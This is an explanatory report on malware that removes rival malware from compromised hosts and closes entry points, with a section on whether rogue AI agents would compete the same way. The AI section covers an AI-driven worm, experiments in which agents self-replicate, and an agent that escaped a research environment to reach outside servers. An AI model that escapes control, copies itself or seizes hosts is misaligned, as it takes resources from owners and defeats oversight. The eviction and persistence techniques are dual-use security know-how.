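# Rival malware on the same hosts, and whether rogue AI agents would compete in the same way

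## Compromised hosts, botnets and rogue AI agents

Malware often reaches computers that other malware already occupies, and much of it deletes these rivals. On 28 April 2026, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found a script that begins by removing the tools of a criminal group called TeamPCP. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*, the malware then installs itself and sends its controller a report with a field labelled "PCP replaced", which records whether the removal worked.

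AI systems can now break into computers and install themselves there, at least in tests. It is uncertain whether such systems would compete for machines as malware does if they ever spread uncontrolled on the internet. Many copies of one AI agent could well behave differently from several systems with different goals. Malware is a sensible place to look for evidence, because programs from different parties have competed for the same hardware for at least a decade and researchers have recorded much of it.

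### How an intruder takes a host

A host is any computer or device that runs programs, from a home router to a server with AI chips. A running program is called a process. A host runs many processes at once, and operating systems normally let a process with enough privileges list the others and end them. Eviction, which means removing another party's malware from a host, depends on this feature.

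Hosts exchange data through numbered channels called ports. A service on the host listens on a port for incoming connections. Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely, customarily uses port 23. An open port is harmless if the service behind it is sound and the password is strong. But many cheap devices ship with the same default password on every unit, and their owners never change it. Other devices have a software vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, such as run the outsider's commands.

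A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself between hosts. A botnet is a set of compromised hosts controlled by one operator, the person or group that runs the malware and profits from it. The operator sends instructions through a command-and-control server, which every infected host connects to.

Mirai is a botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that appeared in 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works, based on its source code and seven months of measurements. An infected device probes random internet addresses on two Telnet ports. When a device answers, Mirai tries ten pairs of username and password, drawn at random from a list of 62. If one pair works, the infected device sends the victim's address and login to a report server. Another server, called the loader, then logs in, identifies the victim's processor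 type and installs the matching version of Mirai. The new copy shuts down any rival infection it recognises, waits for orders from the command-and-control server and starts probing for victims of its own.

This crude method worked fast. Within the first minute 834 devices were scanning, and within 20 hours Mirai had infected about 64,500. It peaked at some 600,000 in late November 2016. Rebooting a device, such as a camera, removed Mirai but left the default password in place for whoever probed next.

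### From one botnet to many operators

Mirai started as a tool in a quarrel over video games. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a firm that sold Minecraft server owners protection against attacks that the two men launched themselves. They brought in Dalton Norman to help build and run the botnet. On 30 September 2016, two months after the first infections, one of the three published Mirai's source code, the human-readable text of the program, on a hacking forum, which let anyone alter it and build their own version.

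Many people ran Mirai botnets. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and traced the servers that controlled them to 33 clusters with no shared infrastructure. There were probably fewer than 33 operators. Bursztein, who worked on the study, points out in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that some clusters attacked the same targets, which suggests that one owner ran several of them. His account still makes clear that unrelated groups were running Mirai at the same time and competing to infect the same devices.

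The published Mirai code already ended the processes of other Mirai variants along with those of unrelated malware. The variants attacked each other despite their common origin because they had different operators. This will matter when considering whether copies of one AI model would compete.

The Mirai family is still large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, with authorities in Canada and Germany, dismantled the online infrastructure of four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). Two of the four, Aisuru and Kimwolf, descend from Mirai. Censys, citing Nokia's Deepfield team, which took part in the operation, reports that Kimwolf then broke up into more than 20 competing botnets.

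### What a host earns

The oldest way to make money from these botnets is the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which thousands of hosts send traffic to one target until nobody else can reach it. Operators often launch these attacks on behalf of others. The U.S. Justice Department, in *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, describes "booter" services, which launch them for paying users. Bursztein reports that the creator of a Mirai variant admitted at his trial that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to take out its competitors. One of them, Lonestar Cell, suffered 616 attacks.

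Servers have stronger processors than cameras do, and intruders often use them to mine cryptocurrency, which means performing long calculations in return for new coins from the currency's network. Kinsing, malware listed in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack tools (*Kinsing*, 2021), runs a miner on Linux servers and tries to spread to other hosts around them. The malware's operator keeps the coins, while the server's owner pays for the electricity or cloud service used to mine them.

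A home device has little processing power, but it has a home internet connection. Residential proxy services sell the use of such connections, so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reports an investigation by XLab, a Chinese research team, into a botnet of television boxes. Bandwidth-sharing platforms pay about $0.20 for each gigabyte that passes through a box. XLab estimates that the botnet has more than 100,000 active boxes a day and earns about 500,000 RMB a month, including income from ad clicks and other rentals. That is at most 5 RMB a month per active box, well under a dollar, which helps explain why operators want so many hosts and try to earn money from each in several ways.

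Criminals can also buy access to a host. Google said in late 2026 it was highly confident that Videostrong, a maker of television boxes, had built a backdoor into its products and sold access to criminals. According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), more than a dozen malware families arrived through that backdoor. Most of the add-on programs turned the boxes into proxies or sold their spare bandwidth, and others faked views of online ads.

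Stolen data is the remaining source of income. PCPJack, the program that evicts TeamPCP, searches each host for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. SentinelLABS infers from the kinds of accounts PCPJack looks for that its operator wants to use them for spam, financial fraud and extortion, or to resell them.

One intruder can combine most of these activities. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that took over computing clusters running Ray, a widely used framework for AI work. According to Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure*, the intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords, source code and proprietary AI models, and used the clusters for DDoS attacks. They also shut down competing miners.

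### Rival and shareable uses

Some of these uses leave less of the host for others, and some hardly affect them. Mining is the clearest example of the first kind, because a processor can do only so many calculations a second. If two miners on one server each try to use the whole processor, each gets about half, and one that removes the other roughly doubles its income. In the samples that Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* examined, one of the first things the malware did after infection was to look for other miners, end their processes and make sure they could not start again. Mining also leaves less capacity for the server's legitimate owner, and Tenable's *Kinsing Malware Hides Itself as a Manual Page and Targets Cloud Servers* mentions slower servers and higher costs as the usual signs.

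A use of a compromised host is shareable if it leaves nearly as much for other intruders as before. For example, a thief who copies the passwords stored on a server leaves the originals in place, so a second thief can copy them later.

Selling bandwidth falls between the two. A typical GreedyRat host runs six to eight bandwidth-selling programs at once, so one connection can evidently support several. But they all run for the same operator, so this is little evidence of whether that operator would tolerate someone else's program.

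Competition for the processor is one reason to evict rival malware, but operators can have others. PCPJack does no mining and relies on copied credentials, yet it removes TeamPCP's software before it does anything else. SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of TeamPCP may be behind it, because its targets closely resemble those of the group's early campaigns, but has no conclusive evidence. One possible motive is a personal feud. Another is that two thieves using the same stolen account will probably get it closed sooner, which makes even copied passwords a little less shareable than they seem.

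### AI agents as intruders

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do. It runs a command, reads the result and then chooses its next step. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable processor can run the model, and developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around such a model and released it in a sealed test network of 33 hosts. When the worm captured a machine with a graphics processor, it installed the model there and used it to plan further attacks. In 15 seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 hosts. Earlier worms run on what Guan and colleagues call encoded logic, a fixed set of attacks chosen before release. Their worm generates its logic during the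 attack, after examining each target, and tries a different approach when an attempt fails.

That worm was still doing what its makers built it to do. A rogue AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that acts and keeps itself running outside anyone's authorised control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from the research group Palisade Research, makes the same distinction between AI worms that people deploy on purpose and agents that replicate on their own initiative. The clearest example of rogue AI would be a population of agents that nobody owns or can easily switch off.

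Real incidents have so far fitted the definition less neatly. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of a closed research environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls this a clear instance of unauthorised resource acquisition. It fits the first half of the definition, acting outside authorised control. An agent that also kept itself running there would fit all of it. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions behind such an incident, since people had built the agents to find ways into software and the agents did so. Her objection is a good reason to ask who wanted the break-in in each example, and to keep the term for agents whose presence on a system no longer follows anyone's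 instructions.

A copy is another running instance of the same AI model, with the same weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, including the weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. An agent therefore has to move more than a small program to copy itself. A rival system is a rogue AI agent that comes from a different model or has different goals.

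Palisade's experiments show that an AI agent can install a different model on a machine it hacks, rather than a copy of itself. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that open-weight models such as Qwen moved their own weights to the new machine and started a replica there. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install and start Qwen instead. Outside the laboratory, a rogue agent that installed a different model would create a rival system, even if it passed on all its own instructions. Two instances with identical weights would also be rivals if they worked from conflicting instructions, much as two Mirai variants with nearly identical code worked for different operators.

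### Who decides to compete

PCPJack deletes TeamPCP's files by searching every host it enters for names on a list that a person wrote. The operator can change tactics later by sending new commands or a new version. People decide whether botnets compete, and what they hope to gain largely explains their choice.

An AI agent could make that choice itself. If it found an unfamiliar process on a host, it could work out what the process is, then end it, ignore it or try to negotiate with whoever runs it. It wouldn't need a list of rivals written in advance. It might also choose differently on the next host if the other program there is harder to remove or uses less of the processor. A rogue agent has no operator who needs an income, so what it would fight for, if anything, depends on its goals and on what it needs to keep running.

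Many cases fall between a script that removes the rivals on a list and an AI agent that no one controls. An operator could tell an AI worm to remove all competitors, and the worm would then resemble Mirai with better tools. An operator could instead tell it only to spread and keep running, and leave it to discover that another program is in the way. The human would then have set the goal, but the agent would have decided to remove the other program, which makes Mitchell's question about responsibility harder to answer.

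How an agent would choose is largely unknown. Palisade instructed the models in its experiments to replicate, and The Decoder notes that the experiments tested the models' ability to replicate rather than their tendency to do so.

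## How malware removes its rivals from a host

Malware that infects an occupied host has to identify its rival among the running processes, stop it, and keep it from restarting. Linux, the operating system of most routers, cameras and servers, makes identifying the rival fairly easy. It keeps a directory with an entry for every running process that gives its name, the location of its program file and other details. Much of the malware described below checks this directory one entry at a time.

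One router can carry several botnets at once, as Hilt, Mercês and colleagues point out in *Worm War*, so malware has no technical need to remove its rivals. Operators remove each other's malware because they do not want to share the router's bandwidth. Buyers of botnet software also want this feature. Hilt and colleagues found a forum seller advertising a "pretty good botkiller" in a version of Kaiten, an old family of botnet malware. Other sellers offered a bot killer in a package with a private botnet variant and the servers to run it, for $150 or more.

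### Eviction and disabling security software

Eviction is easy to confuse with disabling the security software that a host's owner installed to catch intruders. Both work by ending processes and deleting files, and the same script often does both. The mining scripts in Trend Micro's study of Linux miners scan a new host for competitors and security software, then remove any they find.

The motives are different, though. An intruder disables security software to avoid discovery, and evicts rivals to have more of the host to itself. Some malware does only one of the two. In 2019 Trend Micro found a mining script copied almost entirely from KORKERDS, an older Linux miner that uninstalls security products. The copy does not uninstall them, but it deletes a long list of other malware, including KORKERDS. MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques has a separate entry, Exclusive Control, for shutting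 other intruders out of a host, and SOC Prime's *C0XMO* (2026) classifies a new botnet's removal of its rivals under it.

Malware that removes its rivals can also end legitimate programs. Trend Micro found that some routines could end any application using resources the miner needs, which might include the owner's database. A long list of processes to kill is therefore weak evidence of rivalry until someone checks how many of the entries are malware.

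### Feuds before Mirai

Malware was removing its rivals before botnets of cameras and routers existed. In early 2004 the email worm Netsky removed two other worms, Bagle and Mydoom, from the Windows computers it infected, and Netsky's and Bagle's authors traded insults in text hidden inside their programs. Netsky's author was a German teenager who seems to have cared more about the fight than about money. By 2010 SpyEye, a kit for stealing online banking passwords, came with an option to remove Zeus, the market leader, from a victim's computer. Thieves can empty a bank account only once, so a second thief on the same computer clearly threatened the first one's income. The rivalry ended in a deal. Krebs on Security reported in October 2010 that Zeus's author had given its source code to SpyEye's author.

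### Recognising a rival

The simplest way for malware to recognise a rival is by its process name. The malware carries a list of names and ends every process that matches one. Momentum, a botnet that Trend Micro described in 2019, carried a list of 438 names, including some belonging to well-known families such as Mirai.

However, a process can change its name. Mirai gives itself a random name of letters and digits each time it starts, so a fixed list of names cannot catch it reliably. Other malware uses a name that resembles a legitimate one. The KORKERDS miner ran as "kworkerds", which an administrator might well mistake for "kworker", a routine part of the Linux kernel. The copied script included "kworkerds" on its kill list.

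A port is harder to disguise than a process name, because only one process can normally listen on a given port at a time. If malware knows which port a rival uses, it can look up the process listening there and end it, whatever its name. But many bots don't need to listen on a port, because they connect outward to their operator's server. The method can also end a legitimate service that happens to use the same port.

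Malware can also check where a program's file is stored and what it contains. Intruders favour temporary folders, which almost any program can write to, and some kill lists consist of known locations. A rival can evade these lists by using another folder or by deleting its file once it is running, since the program keeps running in memory. However, Linux then marks the process's file as deleted. Mirai's killer includes that marker among its text strings, which suggests that it treats a missing file as suspicious.

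Malware can find a rival that has changed its name or location by searching the contents of programs. Its author chooses text that occurs in the rival and is unlikely to occur elsewhere, such as the name of an attack command. Rivals can avoid detection by encoding that text. The Mirai source code in NSFOCUS's *Mirai Source Code Analysis Report* encodes server addresses, passwords and even the strings Mirai uses to find its own rivals, so another botnet searching for these as plain text would miss them.

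Malware can detect some rivals by the connections they need to earn money. A miner usually connects to a mining pool, a server that hands out calculations to many miners and divides the coins among them. The script copied from KORKERDS looks for connections to known mining services and ports and stops the processes behind them, so renaming a miner does not protect it. The miner's operator can, however, move to a new address or route the traffic through a server that is not yet on anyone's list.

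Heavy processor use is another clue of this kind, and a miner can reduce it only by mining more slowly. Checking for it requires no list of known rivals, so it can expose a miner that nobody has seen before. But plenty of legitimate work also keeps a processor busy, and the check doesn't help against a program that quietly copies passwords. The KORKERDS miner also counters this check with a rootkit, software that tampers with what the operating system reports, to hide its processes from monitoring tools.

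The most exact method uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. In March 2026 the security company ELLIO found a Mirai variant, whose operator goes by "0cl", that carries the hashes of 11 rival programs. As ELLIO's *[watchdog]* (2026) explains, the malware reads the program file of every running process, calculates its hash and ends the process if the hash is on its list. A rival can't escape this check by changing its name or moving its file, and a legitimate program has practically no chance of matching by accident.

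Because this method matches only exact copies, the 0cl operator must first obtain each rival program, and the rival's operator can escape by recompiling it with a trivial change. Each type of processor also needs its own version. The 0cl operator's server offered 14 versions of the botnet, all with different hashes, so a list of 11 hashes could not cover even one release of a rival that supports as many devices. This may be why 0cl also searches by name for three families, boatnet, softbot and yamaha. The operator uses the name "boatnet" for 0cl's own program files too, so that entry might catch outdated copies of 0cl as well as rivals.

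Antivirus software uses largely the same techniques and has the same limitation. Except for checking processor load, they all depend on someone having already seen the rival, or at least something it connects to, so operators have to keep studying their competitors to keep removing them.

### What malware leaves running

Malware that ended every unfamiliar process would soon break the device it had captured, so 0cl has a list of processes to spare. The list includes the programs that start the system, run scheduled tasks and handle remote logins. It also includes the main program of Docker, which runs software in containers, packages that keep a program and the files it needs apart from the rest of the host. Ending Docker's main program could bring down the owner's services, which the owner would notice.

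Four other entries on the list are programs that manage the modem in devices connected through a mobile phone network. If 0cl ended them, the device would drop off the internet and the operator would lose access to it. ELLIO concludes that the operator has tuned the list for such devices.

Malware also has to avoid killing itself, which is a danger when it uses the same hiding places and disguises as the rivals it searches for. The botnet C0XMO checks its own process number and file name before it begins a clean-up. PCPJack, the cloud malware that removes TeamPCP's tools, checks each new host's internet address against a list of its operator's own servers so that it does not infect them.

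### Mirai's killer routine

Before Mirai looks for rivals, it switches off the watchdog, a timer on many small devices that restarts the device if its software stops responding. Mirai does this because it does not survive a restart.

Mirai then ensures that only one copy of itself is running. Each copy tries to take a particular port reachable only from inside the device. If the port is already in use, the new copy treats this as a sign of an older copy and signals it to stop. According to NSFOCUS, the older copy then stops scanning and attacking and exits. If a process still holds the port, the new copy can forcibly end it. This works only between copies that use the same port number, which anyone building a variant from the published code could change.

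After giving itself a random name, Mirai starts three modules in parallel: one that attacks, one that scans for new victims, and one called the killer. According to Sinanovic and Mrdovic (2017), the killer first ends any process using ports 22, 23 and 80, which normally serve SSH, Telnet and web pages. It then occupies those ports itself so that the old services cannot restart, which helps keep later intruders out.

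Antonakakis and colleagues mention only ports 22 and 23. The difference may arise because operators can choose whether to include the Telnet code when they compile the program. This stage is very crude. It removes any rival that holds one of those ports, along with the device's legitimate login service and the web page its owner would use to change the settings. It also hindered research. When Antonakakis and colleagues tried to identify infected devices from internet-wide scans, they found that Mirai had often shut down the services that would have answered.

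In its next, more selective stage, the killer repeatedly scans the running processes for malware that other people installed. It checks whether a program's file has ".anime" in its name, the mark of a competing botnet. Other checks look for telltale text inside the program. NSFOCUS's listing includes strings for the Qbot, Zollard and Remaiten families. One of the Qbot strings decodes to "HTTPFLOOD", the name of a type of attack. When the killer finds a match, it has the operating system end the process immediately, before the program can save anything or close down properly.

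Mirai keeps searching for rivals as long as it runs, so it also catches those that arrive later. Many of its descendants do the same. taogoldi's *Mirai-like ELF Reversing, Part I* describes a sample whose killer repeatedly disables the tools another intruder would use to download malware, then ends any process that matches its internal checks.

Mirai was built to remove Qbot (also called Bashlite and Gafgyt), although Antonakakis and colleagues regard Mirai as an evolution of Qbot. By the time of *Worm War*, newer Qbot variants could also uninstall other botnets.

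### Miners on Linux servers

Ending a rival miner's process often stops it for only a few minutes. Malware on a server usually creates a scheduled task that checks every few minutes whether the malware is still running and restarts it if not. Miners that compete for servers therefore delete each other's files and scheduled tasks as well as ending the processes.

Kinsing, the Linux miner from the previous section, is typical. Its installation script ends other miners' processes, deletes their files and clears their scheduled tasks. It also removes containers in which rivals are mining. The scripts that Trend Micro analysed in 2020 search containers too. Miners inside and outside containers share the server's processor, so a script that checked only outside containers would leave some rivals running.

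Pacha and Rocke, two groups that competed for Linux cloud servers in 2019, both used malware that shut down other miners. Pacha's also blocked the host's connections to a list of internet addresses, including some that Rocke used. Cutting a program off from its operator can be as effective as deleting it, because the program can no longer fetch updates or receive instructions. Rocke's malware was also known for uninstalling cloud security products. Skidmap, another Linux miner of the period, is better documented for disabling defences than for removing rivals. Trend Micro reports that it weakens a host's security settings and gives its operators a way back in.

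When more than two miners share a server, the gain from evicting rivals depends on how many are removed. Suppose five equally demanding miners each get a fifth of the processor. If one of them removes another, the remaining four get a quarter each, a 25% gain for all of them. If it removes all four rivals, its income rises fivefold. A partial clean-up helps the surviving rivals as much as the miner that carried it out, which is a good reason to use a long list of rivals to remove. In practice the shares will rarely be so even, but removing more rivals still increases the gain.

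The earnings can be small. Trend Micro found three cryptocurrency wallets in three of its samples and estimated that the malware had earned about $777 in all by September 2020, though the operators may have had other wallets. Removing rivals still makes sense at this scale because it takes little effort and the host's owner bears any damage from ending the wrong program. An operator can copy a kill list from someone else's script, as the operator who borrowed from KORKERDS did, and running it takes very little time on each host.

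A DDoS botnet gains less predictably from removing rivals. Two botnets on the same camera interfere with each other only when both are using the connection heavily, for instance when their operators launch attacks at the same time. Operators still remove each other's malware. They may do so partly because a rival that can remove other malware will strike first if it is left in place, and partly because a botnet's size is a selling point.

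### C0XMO

Botnets in 2026 still use Mirai's basic approach, but the better ones remove rivals far more thoroughly. FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, discovered C0XMO in March 2026. It is a new variant of Gafgyt, the family that Mirai set out to remove ten years earlier, and it spreads through a flaw in DD-WRT, an alternative operating system for routers. ASCII.jp published Fortinet's analysis in Japanese translation as *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026).

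Before it removes rival malware, C0XMO copies itself to several hidden files, creates a task that starts it every 15 minutes, and adds itself to the files that run when a user logs in. It then makes sure that it will not end its own process, compares the name of every running process with a blacklist, and ends any that match.

The blacklist covers four kinds of program: botnet malware, network services, programming tools, and utilities that security testers use to simulate attacks. Only the botnet malware is clearly a rival. The testing utilities might or might not belong to one, because criminals use them too. C0XMO may stop the network services and programming tools because they could interfere with it or help someone else get in, though Fortinet does not give a reason for each.

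According to Fortinet, C0XMO uses one list to choose which processes to end and a second to choose which files to delete. After ending a program, it looks up where the program was stored and deletes the file if that location is on the second list, which contains places where known malware is stored. A programming tool on the first list could therefore be stopped without being deleted, and the owner could start it again. Red Hot Cyber gives a simpler account, in which C0XMO destroys the files of everything it finds.

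C0XMO finishes by removing whatever would bring a rival back: scheduled tasks, startup scripts, system services and lines added to login files. It needs to check so many places because a rival such as 0cl can restart itself in several ways. 0cl uses two kinds of scheduled task, a system service that revives it within 30 seconds, an ordinary startup script and another for Android devices. It also marks its program file as unchangeable, so a simple attempt to delete it fails. If any of the startup entries survives, 0cl comes back. C0XMO's clean-up, as Fortinet describes it, covers most of them, but Fortinet does not mention the Android script. The clean-up would not help if C0XMO's blacklist failed to recognise 0cl, which is quite possible because 0cl runs under the name of a normal part of the Linux kernel.

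### PCPJack

PCPJack targets one group, TeamPCP, whereas Mirai and C0XMO remove many rivals that their authors may know only by name. PCPJack's installation script first creates a folder for itself and checks the host's address against its operator's servers. According to SentinelLABS, it then searches running processes, system services, file locations and containers for TeamPCP's known names. After removing what it finds, it installs the software it needs, downloads its own modules and arranges to restart automatically. C0XMO works in the opposite order, establishing itself on the host before it removes rivals.

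SentinelLABS at first wondered whether a security researcher had written the script to clean up TeamPCP's infections. Before further modules arrive, the script does only what a well-meaning, if illegal, clean-up tool would do. Those modules steal passwords and spread to other hosts, which ruled out that explanation.

The kill list is ambiguous evidence about who is behind PCPJack. Every name on it had already appeared in public reports about TeamPCP, so an outsider could have compiled it from those. However, one of the names had received very little attention, and a list that covers only one group is odd for someone who just wants a clean host. SentinelLABS points out that other gangs that steal passwords from cloud servers also leave recognisable traces, and a general clean-up could have included them. The narrow list fits a grudge or close knowledge of TeamPCP better than it fits opportunism.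 Because the list is narrow, PCPJack leaves most other intruders running, including miners that slow the host down.

Before installing itself on a newly reached host, PCPJack checks for its own files and stops the installation if it finds them. A new copy of Mirai instead replaces the older one. Programmers chose both rules in advance, and either rule prevents two copies from duplicating work on one host.

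PCPJack is unusual among the programs described here because its reports include a "PCP replaced" field, which gives the operator a record of how often the eviction worked. A kill list shows which rivals an author expected the malware to meet, but not whether it ever met them. PCPJack sends its reports to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. SentinelLABS tested the access token it had found in the malware, but Telegram rejected it as invalid.

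## Closing the way in after an infection

Removing a rival doesn't keep it away, because the flaw or weak password that let it in is still there. CounterCraft, a company that runs honeypots (decoy servers that attract and record attacks), saw Kinsing, the Linux miner, return after being removed. An automated attack used a flaw in the Apache web server to install Kinsing on a honeypot. A few minutes later another automated attack removed Kinsing and installed its own miner, and Kinsing was back a few minutes after that.

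Kinsing had failed to set up anything on the server that would restart it. CounterCraft concluded that Kinsing's operators instead attack an infected server again if it stops contacting them. Both attackers probably came in through the same flaw. If so, neither had closed it, since the other attacker got in after Kinsing and Kinsing then got in again. Two attackers like these could keep replacing each other indefinitely.

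The same problem occurred on a larger scale with Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders. In late 2023 someone sent its devices an update that removed the malware and installed itself instead. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025. Mozi was spreading through the same old vulnerabilities, although some of these hosts may never have received the update.

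Lockout means closing the entry point after an infection so that nobody else can use it. An intruder can occupy the port, change the host's firewall rules or password, or repair the flaw it used to get in. These methods differ in how much work they take, whether they survive a reboot, and whether they hide the host from defenders who scan for vulnerable machines.

### Occupying the port

The easiest method is to take over the vulnerable port, as Mirai's killer does with Telnet. This takes only a few lines of code, and the malware's author does not need to know who made the device. However, it also stops the operator from logging in through Telnet. If Mirai crashes, its operator and any rivals will usually have to wait for a reboot to get back in.

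A reboot undoes this lockout, because it removes Mirai and starts Telnet again. Malware that restarts with the device could retake the port each time, although another intruder might get in first. The Mirai variant 0cl restarts this way, and ELLIO found that it also disables the watchdog timer, as the original Mirai did.

Occupying the port hides a host from scans for open Telnet ports, but Mirai leaves other services running, including encrypted web pages (HTTPS) and file transfer (FTP). Antonakakis and colleagues obtained 342,015 HTTPS replies from infected addresses and identified the device's type, maker or model in 79% of them. Infected devices can also be recognised when they scan for victims, because Mirai sets the sequence number in each connection request, which is normally random, to the address it is probing. Defenders can therefore detect Mirai just by recording the traffic they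 receive.

### Mirai's gap on port 2323

Mirai scans for Telnet on ports 23 and 2323, but its killer module closes only port 23. Some network operators move Telnet to port 2323 to avoid the constant login attempts on port 23. Mirai can infect their devices, but it leaves port 2323 open to other attackers.

Suppose a camera accepts Telnet logins on port 2323 and still has its default password. A device infected with Mirai finds the camera and guesses the password, and the loader installs Mirai on it. The killer looks for a process on port 23, finds none and occupies the port. The Telnet service on port 2323 keeps running and accepts the same password, so a device from another Mirai botnet can get in the same way. If the new program recognises the older one and ends it, the second botnet takes over the camera. Otherwise both programs keep running.

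Fewer intruders look for this opening than for Telnet on port 23. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, saw about 100,000 to 150,000 sources a day scanning port 23 and 5,000 to 10,000 scanning port 2323. SANS found that an infected device can scan about 200 addresses a second, and Mirai's published code sends one probe in ten to port 2323. If all the sources scanning port 2323 did so continuously at that rate, one would reach any given camera every five to ten hours. Each tries ten of Mirai's 62 logins, so about one visit in six would succeed, and a rival would still get in every one to two and a half days.

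This estimate is rough because many infected devices scan more slowly and variants use different password lists. Still, an operator who hoped to keep the camera for weeks would also need to close port 2323, which would take only a small addition to the killer.

### Changing firewall rules or passwords

A firewall controls which connections a host accepts, so an intruder can use it to block a port without stopping the service behind it. Hajime, a botnet discovered in October 2016, competes with Mirai for the same devices. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues report in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* that Hajime blocks ports 23, 5358, 5555 and 7547 as soon as it infects a device, presumably to prevent reinfection.

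Blocking ports takes only a few commands, but the malware's author has to choose the right ones. Hajime's list has gaps too, since it leaves out ports 81 and 9000, which Hajime was also using by 2018 to get into some cameras and video recorders.

Firewall rules can survive a reboot if the intruder saves them to permanent storage. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) explains that on the typical device Hajime infects, the rules exist only in memory and are lost when the device restarts. Herwig and colleagues found that the median Hajime infection lasted about five hours, which they take as a sign that devices often reboot and are reinfected. While the rules last, a blocked port looks closed from outside, so blocking it hides the host about as well as occupying it does.

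Changing the password would keep out other intruders who rely on lists of default passwords. It would also lock out the owner, who might then reset the device and remove the intruder that changed the password. The service would still answer scans, though a scanner that tests default passwords would no longer flag it. The new password would survive a reboot only if the device stored it permanently, and some cheap devices have a password built into their firmware, the software that the maker installs. A new password also would not stop intruders who exploit a software flaw, because they never need to log in.

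### Guarding or repairing the flaw

In January 2020 the security company FireEye found an intruder blocking others from exploiting a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that companies put in front of their servers to manage traffic. Ballenthin and Madeley (2020) describe how the intruder's program, which they call NOTROBIN, works in *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor*.

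To exploit this flaw, an attacker writes a file of commands into a particular folder, then requests the file, which makes the device run the commands. NOTROBIN checks the folder eight times a second and deletes files that look like attacks, ideally before anyone can request them. It leaves files with a secret key in their names, so its operator can still get in. FireEye recovered nearly 100 different keys and never saw the same copy of the program at two clients, so a competitor who learned one key would have had little use for it elsewhere.

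FireEye examined the records of one device. Several intruders had broken into it before NOTROBIN arrived on 12 January. Over the next three days, NOTROBIN blocked more than a dozen attempts to break in.

NOTROBIN does not repair the flaw, so it has to keep running to block other attackers, and a scheduled task restarts it if it stops. It might also block a vulnerability scanner that tests for the flaw by trying the attack, causing the scanner to report the device as safe. However, NOTROBIN listens on a port of its own, which FireEye calls a reliable sign of infection.

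The intruder removed cryptocurrency miners before installing NOTROBIN. FireEye suspects that this was because the miners' heavy processor use might attract the administrators' attention, so the intruder was apparently not trying to free up the processor. FireEye thought the intruder might be collecting devices for a later campaign, but had not seen anyone return to use them.

*Patching for persistence*, by Johns, Brook and Edmonds, published in August 2025 by another security company, Red Canary, describes an intruder who genuinely repaired the flaw used to break in. The flaw was in Apache ActiveMQ, software that passes messages between programs, and the intruder used it to enter cloud servers. On one server the intruder installed a remote-control tool, changed the settings to allow remote logins with full privileges, and used such a login to download malware that Red Canary named DripDropper.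 DripDropper added further ways back in. Finally, the intruder replaced the vulnerable files with two downloaded from an official Apache site, which fixed the flaw.

A repair like this takes more preparation than blocking a port. The intruder has to find the right fix, install it without breaking the server, and set up another way in beforehand. But the lockout survives a reboot because the new files are on the disk. A restart may even be needed to complete the lockout, since programs of this kind normally load such files when they start.

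The repair also keeps vulnerability scanners from flagging the host, because they will find the fix installed. Johns and colleagues think this was one of the intruder's aims, along with keeping others out. The two aims are connected, because a clumsy attack by someone else could alert the defenders, who might then discover both intruders. Red Canary advises administrators to check who installed a fix as well as whether it is there.

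Kinsing has spread through the same ActiveMQ flaw, but Red Canary attributes the repair only to the intruder behind DripDropper. On CounterCraft's honeypot, Kinsing seems to have left its entry point open.

Intruders can rarely make such repairs on routers and cameras. A lasting fix usually means installing new firmware, which Symantec says is done differently on each device and sometimes requires physical access.

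### Worms that shut others out

The intruders behind NOTROBIN and DripDropper locked others out to protect their own access. A few people have released worms whose apparent purpose was to keep other malware out.

One of the earliest examples was Welchia, also called Nachi, which appeared on 18 August 2003 while a worm called Blaster was spreading among Windows computers. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, reported that Welchia used the same Windows flaw as Blaster, removed Blaster if it was present, and tried to download Microsoft's patch. Symantec rated Welchia 4 on a five-point threat scale and warned that it made computers unstable.

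Welchia also installed the patch badly. According to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* (2003), computers could remain vulnerable afterwards and have trouble installing the proper version. The patch did not appear in Windows' list of installed software, so an owner checking the list would not have known about it. Even a correct installation would have left some computers open to Welchia, which could also enter through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, that this patch did not cover.

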